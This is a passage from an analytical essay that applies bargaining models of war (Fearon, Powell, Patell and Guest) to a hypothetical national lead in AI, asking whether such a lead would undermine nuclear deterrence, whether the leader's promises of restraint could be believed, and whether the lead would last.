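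Finally, other countries affect how long a settlement lasts. After their defeats, France allied with Russia in the 1890s and Germany tested forbidden weapons on Soviet soil in the 1920s. A country under an AI leader with no rivals would have no outside help, so it might take much longer to challenge the terms than the historical averages suggest. But an outside threat can also make the losers more willing to accept a settlement. West Germans had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Americans while the Soviet army was across the border, and a leader with no rivals could not offer protection from a third power.

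## Why is a dominant party's promise hard to rely on?

If peace lasts longer after dictated settlements because only the loser needs to be deterred, the winner can still change the terms. People living under those terms have to judge how far they can rely on the winner's promise to leave them alone. Political scientists have partly answered this question with a simple model of bargaining.

### When does force pay?

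War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

In his model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 to each of them, such as a disputed territory. A holds a share *x* and B holds the rest. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. On average, then, a war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A has no reason to fight if its share is larger than p − cA. B has no reason to fight if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that A's share is smaller than p + cB. Neither side can gain by force, therefore, if

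p − cA < x < p + cB

Fearon gives the example of two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 on average to each. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each at least $31. As long as war costs something, there are always some splits that both sides prefer to fighting.

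The costs of fighting are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a state that sees little to gain from winning has high costs even if it expects few casualties.

Fearon used the bargaining range to explain why wars happen, and it also shows which terms are safe from revision by force. If A's share lies outside the range, one side would gain by fighting. That side may not need to fight, because the other would usually rather concede.

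### Four cases

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only as an illustration.

| Case | p | cA | cB | Shares for A that are safe from force | A's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 is safe |
| Parity, after A gains strength | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 is too small |
| High costs, after A gains strength | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 is safe |
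| Dominance | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.94 to 1 | 0.7 is too small |
| Decline after dominance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.95 is too large |

When A and B are equally strong, an even split is safe. If A's chance of winning a war then rises to 0.7, A can expect 0.6 from fighting, which is more than its current half. A could probably change the terms with just a threat, because B would rather let A have anything up to 0.8 than fight.

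The same gain in strength makes no difference if each side would lose 0.6 by fighting a war, as it might if both had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. A could then expect only 0.1 from a war. Even certain victory would be worth 0.4, less than A already has. Mutual deterrence therefore depends more on the damage each side can do than on equal strength. It can keep unfair divisions in place as well as fair ones, since neither side would gain by fighting whether A's share was 0.2 or 0.9.

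Now suppose that A is dominant, with a 95 per cent chance of winning a war and almost nothing to lose by fighting. A could gain by force on any share below 0.94, while B would lose so much by fighting that it wouldn't resist even if A took everything. If A had agreed to a share of 0.7, it could gain another 0.24 by force whenever it liked, so B would keep its 0.3 only through A's goodwill.

Finally, suppose A used its dominance to take 0.95 of the total and then lost most of its lead, so that its chance of winning a war fell to 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. B holds 0.05 but could expect 0.3 from a war. A could expect 0.5, so it would rather concede than fight as long as it kept more than that, and the terms would probably change with or without a war.

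A dominant party can choose the terms of a settlement, but its dominance also lets it abandon them later. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals system.

In these examples, no share is safe at both dates, because a share has to be above 0.94 to be safe while A is dominant and below 0.7 to be safe afterwards. A leader that expected to decline and wanted its terms to outlast its lead would have a reason to take, say, 0.65. But the weaker side would have to trust the leader not to take more while it was still dominant, and would have no way to enforce that promise.

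A leader without much goodwill may still keep a promise if it cares little about the issue. If A cared so little that fighting a war over the issue would lower its payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.01, it could expect only 0.65 from fighting and would accept its settlement share of 0.7. Small countries may keep a good deal under a dominant power for this reason. But a leader that doesn't care enough about a term to fight B over it probably won't fight anyone else to protect it either, as Ukraine found in 2014.

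A related model supports the case of decline. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) models two states that make each other offers but may give up and fight, each unsure how willing the other is to use force. The risk of war in the model depends on the gap between how the two sides share the benefits and how they share power, not on whether power is evenly balanced. There is no war when the gap is small, and the risk generally rises as the gap grows. Powell compares this with Robert Gilpin's account of the great wars over leadership, which traces them to orders that a dominant state had imposed after the last such war and that no longer matched the distribution of power.

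The model has only two states, and their relative strength stays fixed while they bargain, so it can't show what happens as a lead shrinks. It may still help explain why earlier studies of the balance of power disagreed. Some found an even balance more peaceful, some found preponderance more peaceful, and others found no significant relation.

### Fear of the lead to come

A state that expects a rival to gain a lead may attack before that happens. In the many-period version of Fearon's model, A's chance of winning a war is about to rise. Once it has risen, A will demand so much that B only just prefers accepting to fighting. A might want to promise to ask for less, so that B doesn't attack while A is still weak. But no court or police force above the two states can hold A to the promise, and A will have a reason to break it. If B's loss of strength is large enough compared with the cost of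 war, B does better to fight at once.

This can happen even if B doesn't expect an attack. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russian leaders might have wished to promise moderation, but once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to push because Austria would have had to give way. This fear made the German government much more willing to risk a world war, though Fearon doesn't think it produced the First World War by itself.

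A rising state can sometimes reassure its rival by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. An AI leader might try something similar by sharing its models or chips, although it would be giving away what made it the leader.

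Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one mechanism behind several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. These include preventive wars, surprise attacks where the side that strikes first has a large advantage, and fights over territory that would make its owner stronger. Bargaining can fail in each when power shifts in one step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the simplest version, with two states that care nearly as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks if

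Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the other state's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 0.25 is enough to make attacking first worthwhile. In another invented example, a rival's AI programme is about to raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95. Attacking first would then be worthwhile unless the war destroyed about 31 per cent of the prize or more. If the war would destroy at least half, attacking first would never be worthwhile, because a probability can't rise by more than 1.

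On these figures, the prospect of nuclear war should prevent an attack on a rising AI power. But d is a fraction of what is at stake, and a government that expects to lose its independence may put a very high value on keeping it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Other writers think such a war is unlikely. A 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* covers six ways AI could cause the next big war and "why it probably won't".

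In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that this explanation of war is incomplete. If two states fight because they can't trust each other's promises, fighting must solve that problem, or they would have no reason to stop. Destroying one side would solve it, but by their count 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. In their model, a war is a series of battles that use up both sides' resources. Peace becomes possible when so little is left to gain that each side can believe the other will keep to a deal.

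They also show that a large, rapid shift in power isn't enough to cause a war. In their model, peace breaks down when neither side can credibly threaten to fight long enough to make a surprise attack unprofitable. The threat isn't credible because both sides would want to settle as soon as they could.

The speed of the shift also matters. Leventoğlu and Slantchev note that if the two sides can adjust their terms while power is still shifting, the rising state can extract a series of small concessions and avoid war. A gradual AI lead might therefore not cause a war, but existing terms would still change, one concession at a time, before the lead was complete.

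### Can a leader prove its restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince other governments that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage. They focus on "trampling", which means using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI would make trampling possible, since the attacker would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. But a rival that merely believed trampling was about to happen might start a preventive war, so they think the United States has a selfish reason to offer reassurance.

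A dominant party's promise is hard to rely on for two reasons. The power-shift problem is that the promise has to keep binding a country after it has become much stronger. A fine that would hurt the United States today might be trivial if AI made its economy many times larger. The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. Elections bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may want more once they can get it, so a rival could be quite sure that today's president was sincere and still not trust the promise.

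International relations scholars have long studied how a government can make its word believable through costly signals. Patell and Guest apply four kinds, which differ in when the government bears the cost and whether it can avoid it.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | The gains from dominance may outweigh the damage |
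| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending that it can't recover | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a costly commitment for years | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may be too small to matter |

Sunk costs are a poor way for a government to show that it will keep its promise. They are informative only if an honest government would give up more than a dishonest one. But a government that plans to dominate its rivals gains the most from avoiding a preventive war, because it would then get the chance to dominate them. It will accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would, then wait for that chance.

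That leaves penalties that depend on what the leader does. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a penalty at least as large as the gain from dominance restrains even an aggressive government from breaking its promise. Damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish a country only if it still needs something from them. A country that no longer needed them would care much less about its reputation, though Patell and Guest expect it to care a little, because ruling by fear has drawbacks.

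A dominant party's promise is also hard to rely on because its intentions can change. Suppose being trampled would be five times as bad for the weaker party as fighting a preventive war. According to one model, even after the dominant party has convincingly signalled restraint, the weaker party should wait only if it thinks the chance of the other turning aggressive is 20 per cent or less. If being trampled were fifty times as bad, the limit would be 2 per cent. It is hard to imagine a government being that sure about the dominant party's leaders ten years from now.

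A leader could also make itself unable to trample others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them no matter who asks. Rivals would have nothing left to fear if they were certain the guarantee worked. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and also rule out secret ones, perhaps by tracking large numbers of chips inside the United States. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. The guarantee would also have to carry over from each generation of AI to the next. A method for locking in an AI system's behaviour that firmly would be dangerous, because someone could use it to lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

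Some of Patell and Guest's proposals would need no new technology. Congress could tighten its control over covert action and the start of wars. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Patell and Guest don't think any one of these would be enough, but they hope that several together might reassure a rival that wasn't sure it was in danger. A later government could undo most of these measures, however, which is why the type-shift problem is so hard to solve.

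The more ambitious proposals would put the penalty beyond the leader's control. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. A strong enough aggressor might take them back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival. Weapons could also be built to fire only in response to an attack, or to lose power if the United States struck first. Either side might then try to fool the sensors that detect an attack. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

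They conclude that restraint is hardest to prove when everyone is certain that the leader will get its advantage. In practice, a rival would probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to get one, or whether it would want to use one to dominate others. Each doubt lowers the danger the rival sees, so a weaker promise may be enough to keep it from attacking.

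A rival might also expect the lead to be temporary, and then the promise only has to hold until the lead ends. Patell and Guest suggest that a deposit of chips or money could back the promise for a fixed period after the breakthrough, while the rival caught up or the two sides negotiated a new order. This is more encouraging for peace than for a lasting settlement, because a short lead makes the promise easier to believe but gives other countries less time to get used to the leader's terms.

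These arguments are theoretical. Patell and Guest chose the payoffs in their models and did not test them against past cases, and no government has ever held the kind of advantage they describe. Their reasoning does fit the failure of the Baruch Plan, which required the Soviet Union to trust the United States while it still had its bombs.

### How far to trust the model

Fearon assumed that two sides can divide a disputed prize into shares of any size. Some prizes don't look divisible, such as the Spanish throne in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should have it. Fearon argued that governments can usually offer money or concessions elsewhere, and that domestic politics is usually the obstacle to such deals. Powell added that the two sides could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war but none of the destruction. Both would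 prefer that to fighting, so the real difficulty is that the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

A country's survival may be the hardest case. A government can give up half a province, but it is less clear what giving up half its independence would mean. People who believe a rival could end their state may not see each further concession as small. Partial terms such as neutrality or limits on weapons are possible, but they bring back the commitment problem. The dominant party could demand the rest later, so a dominated country that kept a 0.3 share might see it as a delay.

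The model also treats each state as a single person. Fearon himself noted that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while citizens bear its costs. If so, p − cA understates the value of war to the people who decide. Powell describes a country that goes to war abroad because its factions can't trust each other to share what the country has, although a united state would have stayed at peace.

During an AI lead, the decision-makers might be a president and a few company executives. Patell and Guest focus on the government because it could buy the companies' systems and because rivals may not distinguish the companies from the government. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers described AlphaGo, a Go program built by a Google subsidiary, as an extension of American state power. A company's promise to stay neutral might not reassure such rivals at all.

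Divisions inside the leading actor can also make its promises more reliable. A president who needs a vote in Congress to break a treaty has less freedom than one who can do it by decree. This protection depends on how independent the internal opponents are, and an advantage that let one person act secretly and quickly would weaken it. If AI systems replaced the officials who would have to carry out an order, fewer people might also be able to refuse it.

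Fearon's range also depends on both sides knowing the odds, and he thought private information was one of the main reasons for war. If each side in the $100 example is certain of winning, each values a war at $80, so no split can satisfy both. Russian leaders went to war with Japan in 1904 after badly underestimating its army. Japan could hardly correct them. The Russians would have had no reason to believe mere announcements, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win might have helped Russia counter the plan.

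A leader in AI could have a similar problem. Suppose it puts its chance of winning a war at 0.95, its rival puts the leader's chance at 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of what is in dispute by fighting. The leader would insist on at least 0.85, and the rival would refuse to let it have more than 0.7. A demonstration of the leader's strength might change the rival's mind, but it might also show the rival how to defend itself or persuade it to attack soon.

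Better information would not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 partly because it had grown surer that it was dealing with a government it was unwilling to satisfy. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. Uncertainty about an AI lead could therefore make a leader's promise of restraint easier to accept, because the danger may be imaginary, but it could also make agreement on terms harder, because the two sides may disagree about who would win.

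## Would a lead in AI cancel the deterrent of nuclear-armed rivals?

In the bargaining model, a dominant state can take almost everything because it would lose so little in a war. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack are the main reason great powers would lose so much in a war with each other today. An AI leader could therefore take almost everything from a nuclear-armed rival only if its lead also let it escape retaliation.

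An actor has what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" only if it can impose its will on all rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the phrase conflates several different things. A state might locate all of a rival's weapons but doubt the information, or trust the information but decide not to act on it. It might also act and win, but then be unable to govern the loser.

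### Dominance below the nuclear level

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that AI-designed weapons might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. The paper's examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and let the leader decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

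How much a leader could gain from subnuclear dominance depends on what its rivals' nuclear threats can protect. James Fearon, who devised the bargaining model, uses the example of North Korea in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, about 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power was its ally. Now it can deter an invasion by itself. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at a thousandfold, yet they still can't make it do things it strongly objects to. It is hard to see why much would change if AI made that advantage ten-thousandfold.

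Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side may win even if it cares less about the result. A contest between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. An AI leader that could still lose its cities would probably back down first if it threatened a rival's territory or government, but would do better on matters the rival valued less.

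Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if the United States lost the AI race and nuclear deterrence held, it could still defend its own territory. But it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so it would lose much of its power to intervene abroad. The winner could start fights in third countries and expect to win them with non-nuclear forces. Goldstein and Salib think wars might become much more common without much more danger of all-out nuclear war. Fearon also expects the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield to gain some marginal territory. He guesses that AI would on the whole favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

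Only nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). The others would have to hope that a nuclear-armed ally would risk nuclear war for them, and many have no such ally. Military dominance below the nuclear level might therefore be enough to dictate terms to most countries, though not to those best able to challenge the leader.

### Why a rival's arsenal might stay safe

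To escape retaliation, a leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons, cut them off from their commanders or stop them in flight. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology policy official, told 80,000 Hours that AI might help with all three. They doubt that it would give a leader enough confidence to attack, because nearly everything would have to work at once. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so a leader that missed one submarine could lose its cities.

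According to Fearon, the weak point in any plan for a disarming attack is testing. The attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. To use invented numbers, if an attack took a thousand independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. Spare equipment would improve the odds, and a very capable AI system could run better simulations, but the leader couldn't know how far to trust its estimate. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further, arguing that some of the tracking problems are too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

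The rival would also take countermeasures. Many of these, such as decoys and camouflage, are cheap and don't require AI as good as the leader's. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive technology and can't be hacked directly because they aren't connected to a network. Some governments have also arranged to retaliate even if they are destroyed. British missile submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which might order the commander to fire if Britain no longer exists.

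The US has led in this field before. From the 1960s to the 1980s its navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says that the navy was never good enough to make a disarming attack possible, and that the Soviet Union eventually adapted, though slowly.

A simple calculation gives some idea of how much confidence an attacker would need. Suppose that a successful attack would gain the leader an amount G, a failed one would cost it L, and the chance of success is q. Attacking is worthwhile on average only if

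q × G > (1 − q) × L, which is the same as q > L / (G + L)

If failure would be ten times as bad as success would be good, the leader has to be about 91 per cent sure of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, and 99 per cent sure if failure would be a hundred times as bad.

An attack can also partly succeed, and specialists disagree about how much that would be worth. According to Winter-Levy, most academics who study the question think that destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be of little use, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. The US government has long taken another view, known as damage limitation. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think that threats become more credible when an enemy believes the damage can be kept down. In the calculation above, limiting the damage means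 lowering L. If L fell from a hundred times G to ten times, the leader would need to be 91 per cent sure of success instead of 99, which is still a lot of confidence to have in an untested plan. Better AI would not settle how many cities a government would be prepared to lose, because that is a political question.

Lalwani imagines someone telling the US president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this strongly enough to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. American leaders never attacked the Soviet Union, even when only the United States had atomic weapons.

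### Why it might not

People who expect deterrence to fail think AI will let states develop weapons faster and more cheaply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a strong version of this argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects AI far more capable than people to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would then bring complete dominance, even over nuclear-armed rivals, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

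His main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. The war is good evidence that a technological lead can bring subnuclear dominance, but not that it can bring a strategic monopoly, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He extrapolates his claim about nuclear arsenals from how much he thinks AI could invent, and he acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

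Pruet, Makanju and colleagues are more cautious in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026). They ask readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the technology would have reached the level that planners might otherwise have expected around 2130. The United States is building twelve missile submarines to serve for decades, and advances in sensing would have overtaken them before the last one first went on patrol. The tenfold figure is only an assumption. Scientists disagree about whether AI will speed up research much at all, and none of the senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed claimed they could predict the outcome.

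In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming attack has been out of reach because it was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. If one side can add a missile for $1 million and the other has to spend $10 million to intercept it, the defender can't keep up. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. If the leader's costs fell and its rival's didn't, the rival could no longer restore its deterrent by building more weapons, because each would cost the rival more to add than it would cost the leader to neutralise.

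Pimpale's own figures don't quite show that AI could make interceptors cheap enough to tip the balance. In his example the balance tips when an interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold fall, while a tenfold fall would only make the two sides' costs equal. His evidence for such savings is the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. Even if AI made both of these free, total costs would fall by between a half and about two thirds. A tenfold fall would also need very large savings in production. Pimpale thinks these are possible because much of the price of specialised parts pays for design and testing. He may be right, but this is the least certain part of his estimate.

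His scenario also involves very large construction projects, which rivals would notice. Winter-Levy thinks such visible changes would probably give other states more time to respond. He worries more about an AI system that suddenly got better at interpreting intelligence the leader had already collected, because a rival might not know anything had happened. In his view, the outcome depends mostly on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Dangerous gaps could open if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. But the leader's own armed forces would also be slow, since they would have to test the new capability and rewrite their plans before relying on it.

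These debates can go on indefinitely, because for every countermeasure somebody can imagine an AI system that defeats it. Fearon complains that we can't have a useful discussion about policy if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit. He has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the country's five biggest problems in that case. Goldstein and Salib similarly think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the next most common is to assume that it could do anything.

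Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds it unclear whether AI-driven surveillance would undermine second-strike forces, and stresses that there is hardly any evidence yet. Still, the rival has the easier task, because the leader needs to be almost certain that it can disable those forces, whereas the rival only has to keep the leader in doubt. That makes deterrence much more likely to survive a lead that grows over several years. It is less reassuring about a lead that arrives within months, which nobody has shown to be impossible.

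### What would hold the terms in place

How an AI lead affects a settlement depends on whether the rival's deterrent stays intact, comes into doubt or disappears. It also depends on what each term covers, because a nuclear threat protects some things much better than others.

| Terms about | Deterrence intact | Deterrence doubted | Deterrence gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's own borders and government | Mutual deterrence | Each side's guess about whether retaliation would work | The leader's dominance |
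| Limits on the rival's weapons or AI | The rival's consent | The rival's consent, perhaps out of fear | The leader's dominance |
| Countries that no nuclear power would fight for | The leader's dominance | The leader's dominance | The leader's dominance |

If a lead in AI left nuclear deterrence intact, deterrence would support the terms on a nuclear-armed rival's own borders, much as it supported the line through Germany during the Cold War. Those terms would not depend on the AI lead, so the end of the lead would not be a reason for them to lapse. Terms that the leader set for countries without nuclear protection would depend on its dominance, as the terms for Germany did in 1946. The claim that an AI leader would face no deterrent would then be true for most countries but not for its strongest rivals.

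Goldstein and Salib's example of the South China Sea suggests that a lagging power could protect fewer of its allies than before. Much of the settlement might then depend on which places each side believed the other would risk a nuclear war over. Governments can easily misjudge this, and a leader confident in its conventional forces might keep testing what its rival would tolerate.

Belief in an AI lead could weaken deterrence years before the lead was real. Much as Patell and Guest do, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever it can actually do. Pruet and colleagues largely agree with Powell that the weaker side has more reason to act first if the other side's gains are abrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that some leaders would consider sabotage or attacks on data centres.

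Contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a faster race would be more or less dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quick and fairly open race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety, and warns that a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike first.

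Governments have reacted before to capabilities that didn't yet exist. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it had no defence that could have stopped a large Russian attack. But Fearon writes that Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's work on new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. If worries about a future AI threat had the same effect, the rival would strengthen its deterrent while the leader was still trying to get round it.

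According to the most recent assessments, nuclear arsenals are already growing. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote in September that the United States, China and Russia were all trying to upgrade their forces to close what they saw as gaps in deterrence. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Kimball doesn't blame AI for the build-up, but he expects careless use of AI in nuclear operations to make deterrence less certain.

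Political leaders also talk as if a lead in AI would be decisive. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins", and writes that the Chinese government, while slightly behind, sees no way to slow down without losing. China's state security minister has written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to the political science newsletter *We're all going to die?*. Neither Trump's statement nor the minister's is about nuclear arsenals, so they are only weak evidence that either government doubts its deterrent.

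Horowitz writes that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. In the first stage, an AI leader might overestimate how well it could track a rival's forces and take chances in a crisis. Horowitz also expects states that are unsure of their second-strike capability to accept more risk in using AI in their nuclear forces, and suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. Goldstein and Salib worry that a threatened state might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically. Either step might preserve deterrence but would make an accidental war more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which could also strengthen the weaker side.

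If the leader is unsure that an attack would work, the rival's position is safer, but a rival that is unsure its own weapons would survive an attack may concede more than it needs to. It might, for example, accept limits on its AI programme because it overestimated the leader's ability to disarm it. Once it learned the truth, or built weapons it trusted, it would have a strong reason to reopen the agreement, and the leader might not be willing to fight to prevent that. The agreement could therefore collapse while the leader was still ahead.

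A leader that could disarm every rival could dictate terms even to nuclear powers. Goldstein and Salib imagine it demanding tribute or annexing large parts of the world. It might not need to use its weapons because, as Pimpale points out, a credible threat to win almost any war would give it enormous leverage. He also doubts that the leader would have signed a treaty to prevent this, since only the side that was behind would benefit. Nuclear-armed rivals would then have no treaty rights to appeal to, and their borders, like every other country's, would depend on the leader's dominance.

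Even so, the leader would have to keep its rivals from rearming. Nuclear weapons technology is eighty years old, and a country that lost its arsenal would still have people who knew how to build another. Fearon expects that disabling weapons or their communications without destroying them would probably work only for a time, so the leader would also need to destroy them or overthrow the government. After that it would need inspectors, an occupation, or a government in the defeated country that didn't want the weapons back. If the leader later lost its lead, a rival that still wanted a deterrent could start building one.

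A strategic monopoly might also be less useful for governing than for winning. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and against the Taliban, and lost both wars after long efforts to impose its will. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence wasn't the obstacle. An AI leader that replaced soldiers and officials with machines might do better than the Americans, but a settlement term that depended on people's cooperation could still fail at the height of the leader's power.

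## Would a lead in AI last?

If an AI leader's terms hold only while it is supreme, they last as long as its lead, and nobody knows how long that would be. On one view, rivals would copy the technology and catch up, as they usually have before. In his newsletter article *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma cites Britain, which tried to keep its industrial lead and failed, and the United States, which lost its dominance in semiconductors. On the other view, a lead in AI would widen, because AI can help to make better AI and might eventually do most of the work that makes an economy grow.

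### How a small lead could become a large one

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson makes the economic case that a lead in AI could grow. He asks whether the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this, and says his conclusions are tentative.

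His argument starts from the fact that economies have recently grown at a roughly steady rate, doubling about every thirty years. At a steady rate, the relative size of two countries doesn't change. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow equally fast, it will still be eight times the size in a century. But once AI systems and robots can do all kinds of work, a country could spend its output on building more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

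Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 5 per cent a year, which makes *k* 0.0005. A follower three years behind on the same path starts at 87.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate, per year | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
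|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87 | 5% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 200 | 154 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 17 | 667 | 333 | 33% | 2 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 500 | 100% | 4 |
| 19.9 | 20,000 | 645 | 1,000% | 31 |

The follower is three years behind in every row of the table. If both economies had kept growing at 5 per cent a year, the leader would have stayed about 16 per cent larger. In the table, the leader ends up thirty-one times the follower's size.

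The equation gives infinite output in year 20, so it can describe only part of the growth path. Davidson thinks one country could produce nearly all of the world's output only if output eventually doubled every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that output could one day double in weeks. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much.

### Trade, copying and space

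Countries that trade with one another grow together, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves and had the same technology as the United States, they would outgrow it. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output to pull away.

Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. He writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The American share is 25 per cent, which can't rise eightfold, so he presumably means the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world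 output.

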